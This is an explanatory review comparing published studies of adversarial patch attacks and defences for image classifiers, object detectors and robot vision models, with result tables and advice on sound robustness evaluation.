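In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele trained networks against one-image patches, which they considered the stronger attack. They cite an earlier study by Shafahi and colleagues as evidence that training against image-specific attacks also protects against universal ones. In adversarial training, a program attacks the network throughout its training, and the network learns to answer correctly anyway. Half the images in each training batch were clean. Each of the others carried its own patch, optimised for 25 steps to cause any wrong answer.

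The images were 32 × 32 pixels and the patches 8 × 8, or 6.25% of the image. The patches had to stay clear of the central 10 × 10 pixels to avoid hiding the object. The most thorough version of the attack also tried moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right at each step, and kept the most damaging move. Rao and colleagues tested each network with this position search, and counted an image as an error if any of 33 separately started attacks succeeded. The table gives the share of images the network misclassified on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, which has 43 classes of German traffic signs.

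| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, no patch | CIFAR-10, one-image attack | GTSRB, no patch | GTSRB, one-image attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Random pixels, random positions | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Optimised, one fixed position | 10.1% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
| Optimised, random positions | 9.1% | 63.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Optimised, position improved in one random direction per step | 8.7% | 62.8% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
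| Optimised, position improved in the best of four directions | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

Training on optimised patches greatly reduced the error under attack, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. To test whether it also protected against universal patches, Rao and colleagues optimised some on the last 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, keeping each patch in the same position on every image. For the one target class they report, the universal patch raised the ordinary network's error to 74.8%, but the error of the network in the last row was only 9.1%, about the same as on clean images. One-image patches still fooled that network on 45.1% of images, so the universal patch was the weaker attack, as the inequality predicts.

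This test used a single target class at fixed positions. The attack was also fairly weak, since even the unprotected network classified a quarter of the images correctly.

### A harder test with a different result

Metzen and colleagues found that training on one-image patches gave almost no protection against universal ones. They used Tiny ImageNet, which has 64 × 64 pixel images in 200 classes, and patches of 24 × 24 pixels, or 14% of the image. Their universal attacks ran for 2,500 steps, with 21 combinations of step size and momentum for each kind of starting pattern. Some attacks started from random pixels, others from shrunken photographs or from patches that had worked earlier in the network's training, and some kept the patch free of fine detail. The table gives the share of images the network classified correctly under attack, averaged over five training runs.

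| Patches used in training | No patch | Attack from random pixels | Attack from photographs | Worst of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| One-image patches, five steps from random pixels (ordinary adversarial training) | 57% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| One patch per batch of 128 images, five steps from random pixels | 58% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| A single patch, updated once per batch | 49% | 41% | 9% | 9% |
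| Patches from a stored set of 1,000, adjusted to one image in five steps (Metzen and colleagues' method) | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% |

In Metzen and colleagues' study, ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under the worst attack from 2% to only 6%. This seems to contradict Rao and colleagues, but they optimised their one-image patches for 25 steps, while Metzen and colleagues used five.

The five steps were also small. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the program drew the step size for each image at random between 0.0001 and 0.1, with every tenfold range equally likely. The median step size was about 0.003, so in half of the cases five steps moved no pixel by more than about 0.016, or four of the 255 brightness levels. Most of these "optimised" patches were still nearly random noise, and Rao and colleagues' table shows that training on random noise gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10.

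Small steps can't be the whole explanation, because the patches shared by 128 images used steps of 0.2, large enough to reach any colour in five steps, and did no better. The starting pattern seems to matter more. Metzen and colleagues' own method also fits each patch to a single image in five steps, but it starts from a pattern that already works fairly well. It stores 1,000 patches, each with its own target class, and tries five of them on every training image. It then improves the most harmful one and moves the stored copy a quarter of the way towards the improved version, so each stored patch accumulates what worked on many images. Accuracy under the worst attack was 53% when the stored patches began as photographs and 23% when they began as random pixels. The full method took about two days on one graphics processor, an hour longer than ordinary adversarial training.

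The two studies therefore don't really conflict. Training on one-image patches can protect against universal ones if the training patches are strong, but Metzen and colleagues showed that weak ones are not enough. A side experiment by Rao and colleagues also suggests that strength matters. When they doubled the steps for patches at random positions from 25 to 50, the network's error under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 63.3% to 35.7%. On the traffic signs, where the error was already low, it rose slightly, from 16.4% to 20.0%.

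The studies also differ in patch size, number of classes and the strength of the universal attack, and neither includes the other's test. Testing Rao and colleagues' best network against Metzen and colleagues' full set of attacks would show how much its 9.1% error depends on a weak test.

Findings about faint noise may also be a poor guide to patches. Rao and colleagues rely on a study by Shafahi and colleagues, which concerned faint universal perturbations. When Metzen and colleagues repeated their patch experiment with such perturbations, ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under the worst attack from 3% to 21%, a much bigger gain than it gave against patches.

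### Models overfit to patches too

A model can overfit to the patches it trains on, much as a patch can overfit to its training images. The clearest case is the network in the fourth row of Metzen and colleagues' table, which trained against a single patch that began as random pixels. It learned to resist patches optimised from noise, but an attacker who started from photographs found others that worked.

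Training against more varied patches improves the defence, just as training on more images improves a patch. On the traffic-light detector, Metzen and colleagues compared a stored set of ten patches with a single stored patch, using a single optimisation step each. Under the worst attack, the detection score was 0.27 with ten patches and 0.17 with one. Without an attack, it was 0.41 for both.

Models can also overfit to a patch's position. Rao and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network on patches at one fixed spot, and its error rate was 3.0% when the test patch was in that spot. When the attacker could choose the position, the error rate rose to 93.9%, which is worse than after training on random pixels at random positions. *IPG* cautions more generally that if the attacks in adversarial training always occur in certain places and shapes, the model may resist only the patches it has seen.

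Separate programs that detect patches have the same weakness. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences on 94,000 pictures carrying 94 different universal patches. One defence, SAC, outlines the patch and removes it. Against a type of patch absent from both SAC's original training set and the new collection, the person detector scored 4.17 out of 100 with SAC's protection. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their more varied collection, the score rose to 71.29. Another defence, Adyolo, improved much less with the same retraining, from 18.29 to 22.36.

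In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity of robot-control models to train a detector on one universal patch. It flagged every frame containing that patch or random noise, but only 5.74% of frames with a white square and 2.17% with a black one. A second detector, trained on a picture of a robot gripper, flagged only 19.71% of the noise patches. Each detector had apparently learned what its own training patch looks like. A one-image patch might look enough like noise to trigger the first detector, but the paper leaves unseen attacks to future work.

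### Defences that need the patch to be general

Some defences work only because a universal patch works on many images. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) finds the region of an image that most influences the model's answer and pastes it onto a set of clean images. If the region changes the answer on most of them, SentiNet reports an attack. It also pastes on a noise patch of the same shape, to rule out regions that cause errors only by covering things. Across three kinds of attack, it caught 96.22% of the attacked images and passed 95.36% of the clean ones.

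Chou and colleagues found that an attacker could evade this test only by weakening the patch until it was no longer universal. The test therefore protects a camera on the road well, but it does little against someone who uploads an image with a patch made for it, because that patch fails on other pictures and so looks harmless in the test.

In *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked face recognition with patterns that work for only one or a few people, such as printed glasses. SentiNet caught 0.7% of them, while their own system, TaintRadar, caught more than 73%. TaintRadar covers up the region that supports the model's answer and checks how far that answer drops in the model's ranking. It needs only the one picture, so it doesn't matter whether the pattern would work on other pictures. A true one-image patch is more specialised than the glasses,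 so it would presumably be at least as hard for SentiNet to catch.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models* presents the newest defence of this kind, which is for robots. The defence relies on the observation that patches which transfer across tasks all disturb the model's view of the robot itself. It compares the arm's true position, measured by joint sensors, with the position estimated from the model's visual features. If the two differ greatly, it treats this as a sign of attack and blocks the suspicious parts of the picture. With the defence, the robot model OpenVLA succeeded in 42% to 75% of trials under seven optimised attacks, compared with 0% to 10% without it. On a real arm, success under attack rose from 5 to 16 of 20 trials.

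This defence also held up when the attacker knew about it. Patches that had to leave the robot's features intact, or keep the measured difference small, became about as weak as random noise. But according to the paper, a patch made for one task could change the model's features for the objects without changing those for the arm. Such an attacker would need to know the task and its objects in detail. The patch would also have to work on many frames, because the camera image changes as the arm moves, so it would be specific to a task rather than to one image.

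Dutta and Zhang (2025) tested six defences in *IAP*. Two of them stopped conspicuous one-image patches almost as reliably as universal ones, but patches that blended into the picture got past most of the six.

Some defences work whether or not a patch is universal. For example, clipping long feature vectors gave ResNet-50 similar accuracy against universal and one-image patches. Certified defences go further by proving that no patches of either kind, within a stated size and number, can change certain answers, though with some loss of performance. With one universal patch in the picture, the two certified defences that Zheng and colleagues tested gave the detector YOLOv3 scores of about 69, compared with 87 for the best uncertified defence and 32 with no defence.

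### What a sound test reports

Evaluators should state which attacker they imitate, and any general claim of robustness needs tests against both universal patches and patches fitted to a single image. Zheng and colleagues used only universal patches, so their ranking of defences applies to an attacker who can't see the image in advance. Metzen and colleagues' 53% also comes from tests against universal patches, and a patch fitted to each test image could do more harm.

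When a study runs both attacks with the same patch size, positions and pixel range, one-image patches should fool the model on at least as many images as the universal patch does. If they don't, the one-image attack stopped too early and the model looks more robust than it is. Including the finished universal patch among the one-image attack's starting points prevents this.

An evaluation should also report how much effort went into the attack. One of Rao and colleagues' networks, trained on patches at random positions, had an error rate of 18.1% when the attack ran for 100 steps and 57.2% when it ran for 1,000. Metzen and colleagues found that, when the patch started as random pixels, only a few of their attack settings sharply reduced the accuracy of the network with ordinary adversarial training. That network also kept 22.9% accuracy against a search method that doesn't use gradients,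 compared with 6% against the strongest gradient-based attack. Someone who tried only one or two attacks could easily have overestimated its robustness.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* reports that earlier studies of patch placement either optimised on a handful of images or tested only a few positions. Tests of a defence should include positions, starting patterns and kinds of patch that were not used to train it.

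A defense should be scored on the model's final answers. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. Averages can also hide failures. With SAC, the person detectors scored 60.88 on average across all attacks and models, but only 20.62 in the worst case.

A defence can lower a model's performance when there is no attack, so the report needs results on clean inputs and with a random-patch control. Horiba and colleagues' defence raised one robot model's success rate under an intermittent attack from 6.2% to 7.6%, but lowered it from 41.4% to 36.6% without a patch.
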